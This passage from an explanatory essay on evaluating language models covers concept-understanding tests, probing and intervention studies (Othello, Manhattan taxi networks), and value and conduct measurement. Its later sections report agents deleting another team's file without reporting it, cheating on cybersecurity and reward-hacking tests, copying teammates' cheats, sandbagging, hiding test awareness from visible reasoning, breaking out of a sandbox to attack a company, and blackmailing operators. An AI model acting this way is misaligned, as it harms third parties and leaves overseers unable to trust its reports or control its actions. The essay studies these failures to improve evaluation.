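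The main experiment used definitions as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The researchers then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
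| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something to make it an example or not | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the share of wrong answers to get the first rate, so that guessing between yes and no would score 1. The models therefore recognized examples much better than chance, but much less well than their definitions would suggest.

These results are good evidence that a correct definition from one of these models didn't guarantee correct use. It is less clear that people are different. To support the contrast, Mancoridis and colleagues show failures that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they didn't give the whole set of tasks to people who could define the concepts. Students can recite definitions they can't apply, and many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write one in iambic pentameter. If so, a definition isn't a keystone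 for people either. When the researchers added correct classifications to the keystone, the models' later performance improved only modestly.

The formal definition is also very strict. It requires f = f*, so a single wrong answer counts as misunderstanding, even if it was a slip. By this standard, mathematicians who choose the wrong cards in Wason's puzzle misunderstand "if". Some of the literary tasks also require more than understanding the concept, because the model has to detect syllables and rhymes, which tokens may hide just as they hide letters.

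A second experiment needs no human comparison. Models wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini 0.03. This means GPT-4o disagreed with its own work about a third of the time, while o3-mini rarely did. GPT-4o's inconsistency is hard to explain if it had a stable but mistaken idea of each concept.

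But o3-mini did badly on another automatic test. The researchers had models write new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answer them, and grade the answers. The average failure rate was 0.62 on the same scale, and o3-mini's was 0.66. Since o3-mini was consistent on one test and not on the other, a single rate can't describe how coherent a model's concepts are. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their rates shouldn't be applied to current models.

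### Right answers and stated rules

A model can also get the changed cases right but give the wrong reason. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell describes her group's experiment with ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle centres on a simple concept, such as inside and outside, and shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every new grid is a changed case, so a correct answer looks like evidence that the solver has grasped the concept.

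The group gave the puzzles to people and to three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. When they got the grid right, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90%. The models' other rules either didn't fit the examples or fitted them but missed the concept. At the models' 70% rate, a model that got 80% of the grids right would get both the grid and the intended rule right in only about 56% of the puzzles.

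The gap between 70% and 90% suggests that accuracy alone overstates how similar these models are to people. But the rules that people and models state don't always match how they reached their answers. A model might have used the intended rule and described it badly, or used a shortcut and then described the rule that the puzzle seemed to call for.

More changed cases can help tell these possibilities apart. The models received each grid as rows of digits, with one digit per colour. Suppose the intended rule is to keep the largest shape, and in every example the largest shape also has the highest digit. A model that keeps the shape with the highest digit will get all these puzzles right. If the tester swaps the colours so that the largest shape has the lowest digit, the model will keep the wrong shape, whatever rule it states.

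## Can evidence from inside the model settle the matter?

A tester who doesn't think to swap the colours can't tell a model that keeps the largest shape from one that keeps the shape whose colour is coded by the highest digit. But the two models compute different things, and anyone who runs a network on their own computers can record every number it computes.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of how little correct answers can reveal about what a program keeps track of. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random, regardless of earlier moves, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Someone who checked only whether its next move was legal would almost never discover that it keeps no record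 of the board.

### Probes and interventions

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer its activity is a long list of numbers, x. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how researchers use a probe, a small separate classifier, to read a fact off this list. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

w · x + b

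The weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples. A positive result means that the fact holds, and a negative result means that it doesn't. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the network's activity contains the information.

That is only a correlation. The activity might track the fact as a barometer tracks a coming storm, without affecting anything the network does. To find out, researchers intervene by changing the activity partway through the computation:

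x′ = x + αv

Here v is the direction that represents some fact, and α is the strength of the push. If the output changes to what would be correct if that fact were true, the network is using the information. This is also a perturbation, but of the mechanism rather than the question.

### A board inside the network

In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on a square.

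Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The training data gave only the names of the squares played, such as E3, and never the board or the rules. The network's preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. When they excluded all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the rate rose only to 0.02%, so the network hadn't simply memorized games.

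They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. More complex probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, but a complex probe might compute the state of the board itself rather than find it already represented in the network. Li and colleagues therefore tried the same kind of probe on an untrained network. It was wrong 26.2% of the time, so the probe's accuracy on the trained network evidently depended on what that network had learned.

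The interventions are stronger evidence. Each one edited the network's activity so that the probe's output changed for one square. Across 1,000 positions, the network's top predictions then differed from the legal moves on the edited board by an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed. Without the edit, the average was 2.68. The network did just as well with boards that could never occur in a real game.

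The earlier linear probes failed because they classified each disc as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. A probe's failure to find a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they had learned similar features of the board.

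*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes this research as evidence of a two-step procedure: the network updates the board, then uses it to find legal moves. This doesn't quite fit the later part of a game, because Nanda and colleagues found that from about the 30th move, the network often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. They suspect that simpler rules are enough once few squares are empty. Editing the board still changed the predicted moves in late positions, so the network seems to use both methods at once.

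### A taxi and an impossible map

Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. Some networks learned from shortest routes and one from random walks. All chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and probes recovered the taxi's current intersection in at least 91% of cases.

The networks did worse on other tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible, so a network with an accurate map should treat the two routes alike. The random-walk network scored 0.50 out of 1 on this test, and a shortest-path network scored 0.10. The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. To check whether occasional errors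 could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

Detours did the most damage to the shortest-path network. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true map.

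In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside these networks in *World Modeling in Transformers* and partly overturned that conclusion. The random-walk network does have an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from its activity at least 90% of the time that the taxi was there. They also "teleported" the taxi in the network's activity by subtracting the direction for its real intersection and adding the direction for one next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the move that would reach the destination from the new place. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of cases when they used randomly chosen intersections.

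The network fails because it confuses one intersection with another. It represents more than 4,500 intersections with only 1,600 numbers, so the directions that represent them overlap. When the signal for the current intersection weakens, the direction for a different one can dominate, and the network makes a move that would be legal there. This happens mostly late in rides that are still far from their destination, a situation that almost never occurred in training. Since these errors aren't random, the comparison with randomly corrupted routes couldn't rule them out.

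| Measure | Shortest paths | Random walks, large network | Random walks, small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Next intersection read correctly after a move | 23.5% | 89.2% | 81.9% |
| Rides with only legal moves | 71.7% | 91.5% | 96.7% |
| Success with frequent detours | 0.0% | 63.1% | 77.5% |

The original conclusion about the shortest-path network still holds. The network encodes the rough direction of its destination but has no good map of the streets. The earlier probe made such a network look much better, partly because it counted positions along typical rides, while the first row of the table counts intersections. The two random-walk networks have maps of similar quality, but the smaller network is more reliable.

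If confusion about position causes the failures, strengthening the network's representation of the correct position should prevent them. When Beckmann and colleagues did this throughout each ride, the large network's share of fully legal rides rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, which removed about two-thirds of the faulty rides. Success with detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, which left about three-quarters of the detour failures in place. Other edits, such as removing the interference from wrong intersections, also reduced illegal moves.

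The detours exposed a real weakness in both kinds of network, but only the internal evidence showed that the weaknesses were different. That evidence showed that a network with a good map could easily fail this test, so by Bayes' rule, failing it was weak evidence that the map was missing.

### How an irrelevant clause causes a wrong answer

The tests with irrelevant clauses did not show what goes wrong inside a model. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) studied this in Llama 3.3 70B, an 80-layer model from 2024. Qu and Gomes wrote their own distracting clauses, which lowered the model's accuracy from 95.0% to 78.0% when it worked step by step. Neutral clauses containing the same numbers lowered it only to 89.8%, so most of the drop came from what the distracting clauses seemed to mean.

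They divide the solution of a word problem into four stages, and use Janet's ducks as their example.

| Stage | Complete by layer | Result for Janet's ducks |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract the problem | 22 | Some items produced, two amounts used, the rest sold |
| Plan the operations | 36 | (x − y − z) × u |
| Insert the numbers | 40 | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 |
| Compute | 80 | 18 |

Probes support three of the stages. After layer 22, they can no longer detect names like "Janet" in the activity just before the answer. The numbers appear at layer 40, and the final answer becomes readable after that. Probes don't work for the plan, because many equivalent formulas could express it, so the researchers copied activity between problems that needed different operations. They found that the plan had formed by layer 36.

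Qu and Gomes used the same technique to locate the failures. They took problems that the model solved with a neutral clause but failed with a distracting one, and copied the activity for the question's words from the successful run into the failing run, one layer at a time. Copying it at any layer up to 22 had the full effect on the answer, but by layer 36, when the model had already formed the wrong plan, the effect had dropped to 10%.

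They traced the planning to 297 attention heads, components that move information from one word's position to another's. Switching these off on problems the model normally solved reduced its accuracy to 2%, while switching off the same number of heads elsewhere left it at 98%. Of the failures they sampled after switching off the planning heads, 91% involved wrong or missing operations. Doubling the output of 134 heads that pushed against the wrong plan let the model solve 51% of the problems it had failed, compared with 19% for random heads. But the explanation is incomplete, because doubling the output of the heads that pushed towards the wrong plan also let it solve 33%.

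This is good evidence that the model hadn't misread the numbers or made an arithmetic error. It doesn't show whether the model misunderstood the clause or took it as a hint, because a model that assumed Oliver didn't want his small kiwis would also plan to subtract them.

The model's written working matters a great deal here too. Without it, Llama solved only 24.1% of the ordinary problems.

### General procedures and rules of thumb

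Beckmann and Queloz propose using findings like these as indicators of understanding. They distinguish three kinds of understanding and look for a different internal structure behind each:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different descriptions of one thing. Claude 3 Sonnet had a direction that became active for the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When researchers forced it to ten times its usual maximum, the model declared that it was the bridge.
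- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes, as the Othello network does with the board.
- **Principled understanding** replaces many separate facts with a rule that produces them.

Their example of principled understanding is a small network that learned addition on a circle of 113 numbers, where 55 + 71 = 126 wraps round to 13. At first it memorized the sums in its training data and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the new sums right. Researchers found that it had learned to turn each number into an angle and combine the angles with rules such as

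cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

In effect, the network had changed from LOOK-UP into EQUATION. This happened only when the researchers penalized large weights during training, which in turn penalized keeping the memorized sums.

Larger models rarely look so tidy. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combined an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the last digit, 5, and the last two digits, 95. The Othello network also contains local rules for particular squares, as well as neurons that track how far the game has gone and favour moves common at that point. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, which run in parallel and range from stored answers to general procedures.

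Beckmann and Queloz argue that a mix of good and shallow mechanisms undermines trust in a model, because the shallow ones can outweigh a good one. In some models, researchers found a part that processes the logical form of an argument correctly but is outweighed by parts that respond to whether the conclusion is believable. Beckmann and Queloz think people are different because they can override their rules of thumb and look for simpler principles. People can do this, but most of those who tried Wason's card puzzle did not.

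Using several partial methods doesn't by itself show a lack of understanding. Claude's three calculations could together give the right answer to sums it has never seen, and even the network that learned addition on a circle combined five versions of the same calculation. It matters more whether the methods together cover new cases. If the methods leave gaps, a perturbation test may find those gaps more easily than a search through the network.

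Beckmann and colleagues turned the idea of indicators into measurements like those in the first two rows of the taxi table and used them to follow a network through training. In the run they studied, the network learned which moves were legal and which way the destination lay before it could reliably distinguish individual intersections. Tracking this progress is more informative than asking only whether the network has a map.

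### Which mechanisms count?

A network can contain information that it doesn't use. A probe can use the taxi network's directions for intersections to predict the latitude and longitude of intersections it wasn't trained on, accounting for 98.8% of the variation in each. Beckmann and colleagues don't show that the network itself uses these coordinates. They cite a 2026 study by Michael Lepori and colleagues, who found that language models sometimes form a representation from a prompt and then fail to use it when the task requires it.

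Interventions can also mislead. Doubling random heads rescued 19% of Llama's failures, so without that comparison a researcher would have overestimated the planning heads' role. A strong edit can also put a network into a state it would never reach by itself, and its behaviour in that state may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

Looking inside a model doesn't remove the need to sample inputs either. Researchers find a mechanism by running the network on particular inputs, and the network may rely on something else for the next input, as the Othello network seems to do late in a game. The clearest results come from small networks whose tasks have known rules, but nobody has a complete list of the facts about the world that a chatbot ought to represent. Outsiders also can't probe a commercial model unless its developer gives them access to its internal activity.

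Even complete access wouldn't remove the disagreement about what understanding is. Chen and colleagues ask anyone who holds a model-based account to specify which internal properties matter. This is easy for Block's conversation machine, because hardly anyone who looked inside and found only a table would say it understands. It is harder for the random-walk network. Someone who thinks an accurate map is enough will say the network understands Manhattan's streets, while someone who also requires it to keep track of where it is will say its understanding is limited. Both can accept all of Beckmann and colleagues' measurements and still disagree, unless they first specify whether the thing to be understood is the layout of the streets or how to navigate them.

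## Does stable conduct show that a model holds the values it is tested for?

A test of understanding measures what a model can do. Developers and regulators also want to know what it will do, particularly when it works as an agent, using software to carry out tasks with little supervision. They call a system aligned if it acts as people want it to. A model may fully understand what people want and still act otherwise.

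Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several programming teams share. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The obvious norm is not to delete what other people need without asking. A tester might want to know whether an agent grasps this norm, meaning that it can tell which deletions would break it. The tester might also want to know whether the agent is disposed to follow the norm, or whether it follows it for the right reasons, leaving the file alone because the other team needs it.

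Four invented agents show how these can come apart.

| Agent | Asked if deleting a file in use is fine | Finds a file in use | Finds an unused file | Finds a file in use, activity log off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the norm, ignores it | "No" | Deletes it | Deletes it | Deletes it |
| Never deletes anything | "Yes" | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Follows the norm to avoid detection | "No" | Leaves it | Deletes it | Deletes it |
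| Follows the norm for the other team's sake | "No" | Leaves it | Deletes it | Leaves it |

The agent that ignores the norm grasps it and behaves with perfect consistency, so it would get a perfect score on a test of consistency alone. The agent that never deletes anything does no harm of this kind, but it doesn't grasp the norm, and it is useless for clearing space. The last two agents behave identically until someone switches off the activity log. They resemble two kinds of shopkeeper in Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy. One charges everyone the same price because a reputation for honesty is good for business, and the other does so because it is right. Customers can't tell them apart until cheating becomes profitable and safe. An agent's reasons therefore matter for prediction as well as for moral credit, because they determine which changes will end its good conduct.

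As with understanding, people can disagree about whether the right behaviour is part of holding a value or only evidence of it. Either way, a test that used only files over 5,000 MB could not distinguish the considerate agent from one that avoids deleting any file above that size.

### Telling a model the rule

Testers who measure an ability usually want a model's best performance, so they can fairly give it extra time to reason or a code tool. When they measure conduct, such help can change the behavior they are trying to measure. For example, an agent that leaves a file alone only when reminded isn't disposed to leave it alone without a reminder.

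*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how warnings against cheating affect what models do. Each of 22 models had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, in 23 cybersecurity tasks, and attempted every task under three prompts. One didn't mention cheating, one told the model to solve the task legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer, and the harshest also listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the harshest prompt. The cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the system that ran the test. Some models may therefore have avoided the most obvious forbidden method without acting on the reason for the rule. Four models cheated more after a warning, but each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so some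 of those increases could be chance.

These models were given the rule, so ignorance of it is a poor explanation. In other tests, models may have misread the limits of the task. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that models, when asked about their own attempts to cheat, described them as wrong less than half the time. They often described the action as allowed, and the institute thinks some of this may be misunderstanding. It counts any action outside a task's scope as cheating, even when no rule explicitly forbids it. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. We can't tell from a cheating rate alone how often models misunderstood the limits and how often they were disposed to ignore them.

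### Do the values that surveys measure stay the same?

Another way to study a model's values is to ask about them. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested this method with the Political Compass Test, in which respondents must agree or disagree with 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", with no neutral option. Their answers place them on two scales, one from left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

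Most earlier studies had instructed models to pick one of the options. Without that instruction, four of the ten models never picked one, and no model did so more than about three-quarters of the time. The researchers read 100 of the answers that didn't fit the format, and in 95 the model emphasized that it couldn't have an opinion.

They then forced two models to choose an answer, and worded the opening question in ten ways. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement moved its score from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), where a negative first number means left and a negative second number means libertarian. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the questionnaire's own website in 2020. Across the ten wordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements.

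The format also affected GPT-3.5's answers. When it had to write a blog post or something similar, it mostly disagreed with 19 statements that it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice version. There were no shifts from disagreement to agreement. This one-sided pattern seems more likely to reflect a general tendency to agree in one format or disagree in the other than 19 separate changes of opinion.

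Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar instability in five newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and either reversed the order of the options or asked for the option's number instead of its text. The answers often shifted by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries. In another experiment, models rated job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for an explanation before the rating significantly changed the results for three of the six pairs of values.

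It is less clear that some of their other changes should leave the answer the same. They told the model to judge the letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, and these people might reasonably look for different things. They also found that a position on one or two cultural dimensions did not reliably predict the grouping based on all six. This was true of countries too, so it isn't a weakness specific to models.

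### Coherent preferences in the same kind of model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict these studies. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which one each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and combined the answers.

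To see whether the choices fitted together, they gave every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and looked for values that best predicted the choices:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the difference between two outcomes' utilities into the probability that the model prefers one to the other. If the average utilities are equal, the probability is 0.5. If they differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average about 84% of the time. The model's preferences are coherent when a single set of utilities predicts most of its choices.

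Larger models had more coherent preferences. A model has a preference cycle if it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models had cycles in less than 1%. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also stayed highly correlated across seven languages, typing errors, new labels for the options and different wordings of the question. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

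Both sets of findings can hold, partly because averaging hides some of the instability. Suppose a model always chooses x when x comes first and 40% of the time when x comes second. Averaging the two orders gives a 70% preference for x, even though the model usually chooses y when y comes first. Röttger and colleagues would count this reversal as a contradiction, whereas Mazeika and colleagues treat it as noise around a preference.

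Measured stability also depends on the range of outcomes. In an invented example, a model gives utilities of −3 to the asteroid, 0.2 to a kayak, 0.3 to a horse and 2.5 to less poverty. After a change of wording, the kayak gets 0.4 and the horse 0.1. The model now prefers the kayak to the horse, yet the correlation between the two sets of utilities is above 0.99 because the two extreme values haven't changed. Political questionnaires contain more items like the kayak and the horse, on which a model leans only slightly and a new wording can change the answer. The general direction can still be stable. When Röttger and colleagues reworded questions for two models, both stayed on the left-libertarian side throughout, and *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way on many different questionnaires.

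The results conflict most sharply over the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's forced choices that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. When Khan and colleagues gave the same model the same set of countries, it favoured some over others if it had to choose, but answered "no preference" for every pair when that option was available.

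Khan and colleagues infer that the preference comes largely from how the question is asked. Their result shows that we can't attribute a strong conviction to GPT-4o from forced choices. However, a slight preference could still matter if the model had to choose, for example when recommending where to send the only available rescue team. Developers may also have trained the model to answer "no preference", which wouldn't guarantee equal treatment. We would have to observe the model's behavior to find out whether it treats the options equally.

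Several 2026 studies examine this link between answers and actions, or repeat older surveys with more care. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated a study of moral dilemmas, including whether to sacrifice one person to save several from a runaway trolley. Results differed by 69 to 100 percentage points across four versions of the prompt that were all meant to bring out the same moral disposition. For example, a prompt that sounds like a request for advice may lead a model to refuse, and a refusal doesn't show what its moral view is. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between the utilities that researchers measure and how models behave. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which studies choices between real tasks, cites two other experiments. One tried to use models' preferences to make them work harder and had no reliable effect. The other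 found only moderate coherence in what models chose to do.

These results weaken Mazeika and colleagues' claim that the fitted utilities guide conduct, though they don't refute the finding that forced choices are coherent. The original evidence for that claim was fairly thin, since the models only answered questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and never had to act on their answers. The largest models named the option with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time.

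### How often do agents cheat?

Tests with agents avoid this problem by recording actions. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring system or the letter of a request without properly doing the task. The test has 25 scenarios, and Faisal reports that they cover 11 software environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Deleting the other team's file is one example.

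| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores is far too large to be due to chance, so models do differ in their disposition to cheat on tasks like these. The low scores also show that frequent cheating isn't inevitable. Small differences between models may still be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

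Each figure is an average over the scenarios, so it doesn't show how the failures are spread across them. Gemini 3.8 Flash might cheat every time in about 16 scenarios and never in the rest. Its conduct would then be stable but harmful. A model that does well on one hazard may also do badly on another. Faisal notes that Google's newest Gemini models, which cheated more than OpenAI's, were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers hide in the material an agent reads.

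A model's conduct can also depend on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the shared record showed that the cheat had been successful, 94% of them cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected", so the belief that the rules allowed cheating can't fully explain the effect. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again even on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

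An agent could therefore do well on many variations of a task when working alone and still behave badly in a team. The relevant change here is one more item in the record of other agents' work, with the task itself unchanged.

### Moral competence and its imitation

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., *Nature*, 2026) proposes a way to investigate the reasons behind good conduct. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them "based on morally relevant considerations". Imitation can be enough for performance, and they call the difficulty of telling the two apart the facsimile problem.

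The roadmap recommends both adversarial and confirmatory evaluations. An adversarial evaluation looks for cases that an imitator would get wrong. Mount Sinai's blood transfusion case would be suitable, since many models kept the old answer even though the parents had consented. Stanford's course notes, *Moral evaluations*, illustrate the idea with two chess positions that look almost the same but differ tactically because one pawn has moved. They also list procedural variation, in which the tester changes how the question is asked. A confirmatory evaluation looks for positive evidence that the relevant considerations affect the output. In the build cache case, for instance, a tester could add a backup of the file, or a message from the other team giving permission, and check that the agent now deletes the file.

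Haas and colleagues describe two further difficulties that make such tests harder to mark. The first is that moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, including some that aren't moral. If the disk is about to fill up and stop everyone's work, deleting the file may be right even without a backup. The second is moral pluralism. Communities differ, for example, over whether a doctor should give a terminal diagnosis first to the patient or to the family. A model that answers differently in two countries may therefore be inconsistent, or it may be responding to a relevant difference. The tester has to decide which before assuming that a change of country shouldn't change the answer.

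*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticizes tests that present a ready-made scenario with its moral features already highlighted. The agent in the build cache was given a request for disk space, not a moral question, and had to notice for itself that someone else needed the file. A model might correctly answer every question about whether deleting the file is wrong, yet never notice the issue while doing a task. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) argues that evaluations should assess the quality of moral reasoning as well as the final verdict. This would catch a model that reaches the right answer through irrelevant considerations and states them, but the reasons a model states may not be the ones that produced its answer.

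The roadmap's tests would provide much better evidence of grasp than multiple-choice surveys do, and some evidence about reasons. They would provide less evidence about disposition, because Haas and colleagues define competence as an ability. UAB, one co-author's university, quotes the paper's claim that competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". That is plausible if models fail mainly because they misunderstand. But a skilled accountant may be better at fraud than an honest beginner, and Kouremetis's models kept cheating after he told them what counted as cheating.

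### What if the model knows it is a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used. It can make a model's conduct depend on a feature that all the variations share, as with the agent that leaves the file alone only while the activity log is on. A model that acts well whenever a scenario looks like a test can pass every variation that still looks like one, just as a driver who slows down for every visible speed camera will pass each check, whatever the road, weather or speed limit.

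Let r be the rate of misconduct in ordinary work, and λ the share of ordinary work that happens to look like a test. Then

r = λr₁ + (1 − λ)r₂

where r₁ is the rate of misconduct in situations that look like tests and r₂ is the rate in the others. As with perturbed questions, 300 passes in a row would limit r₁ to about 1%, but they would put no limit on r₂. If a tenth of ordinary work looks like a test, and the model misbehaves in 20% of the rest and never in tests, it will misbehave in 18% of its ordinary work.

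There is evidence that current models try to work out what a test is for, though they aren't always good at it. Forkast describes how Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI released in 2026, for sandbagging, meaning deliberately doing worse than it could. In about 70% of the samples where the model tried to game one of the tests, it was completely wrong about which behaviour the testers were measuring. A wrong guess doesn't make the result valid, because if the model behaves well due to that guess, its conduct still depends on a belief it won't have in ordinary use. Forkast also suggests that the model keeps some of its awareness of being tested out of its visible reasoning, so testers can't rule out that awareness just because the model doesn't mention a test.

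Awareness of being tested doesn't always improve a model's conduct. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The agents were evidently aware of the scoring, which gave them a reason to cheat. A test may therefore make a model look better or worse than it is in ordinary use, and the size of the error can differ between models.

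The same problem could affect Gray Swan's figures. The company keeps its scenarios private, which makes it hard for developers to train on them, but a model can recognize a scenario as a test without having seen it before. If GPT-6.2 Astra did so and Gemini 3.8 Flash didn't, the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% would partly reflect how well each detects tests. The published rates can't show whether this happened.

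## How should alignment evaluations use perturbations?

Suppose a company wants to know whether its AI assistant tells users about its own mistakes. In one test scenario, the assistant has copied 30 invoices into a spreadsheet but left one out, and the user asks it to write a note telling her manager that the accounts are complete. The assistant can see the omission in its files and should mention it. If a tester wrote many scenarios like this and measured only how often the assistant admitted its mistake, an assistant that apologized for a mistake in every conversation, whether or not it had made one, would get a perfect score.

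### What is the test supposed to show?

Chen and colleagues give a five-step procedure for judging claims about machine understanding. With a change to the third step, it also works for claims about conduct.

1. Specify the system. Here it is the assistant together with the company's instructions and its access to files, because the same model might behave differently with other instructions.
2. Specify the target, in this case mistakes that the assistant made in office work and can see in its files.
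3. Choose a notion of understanding, based on internal models, abilities or both. For conduct, the tester also has to decide whether the claim is that the assistant can tell when a mistake calls for disclosure, or that it actually discloses it.
4. Compare the claim with the evidence, and narrow the claim if it goes too far. If every scenario involves a spreadsheet, the result is about spreadsheets.
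5. Give a verdict on the claim that remains.

The claim also determines how much evidence the tester needs. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a team member at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), contrasts three claims about AI misconduct. The first is that today's best safety training prevents blatant misconduct. The second is that it fails to, and the third is that it fails for the reasons AI risk theorists have given, such as that agents with almost any goal will try to avoid being shut down. An experiment in which models blackmail their operators is strong evidence against the first claim, but it can't distinguish between the other two.

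Similarly, one concealed mistake refutes the claim that the assistant always admits its mistakes. To show that it conceals them to avoid blame, a tester has to compare scenarios that differ in how much blame the assistant would get.

### Six principles from the study of babies and animals

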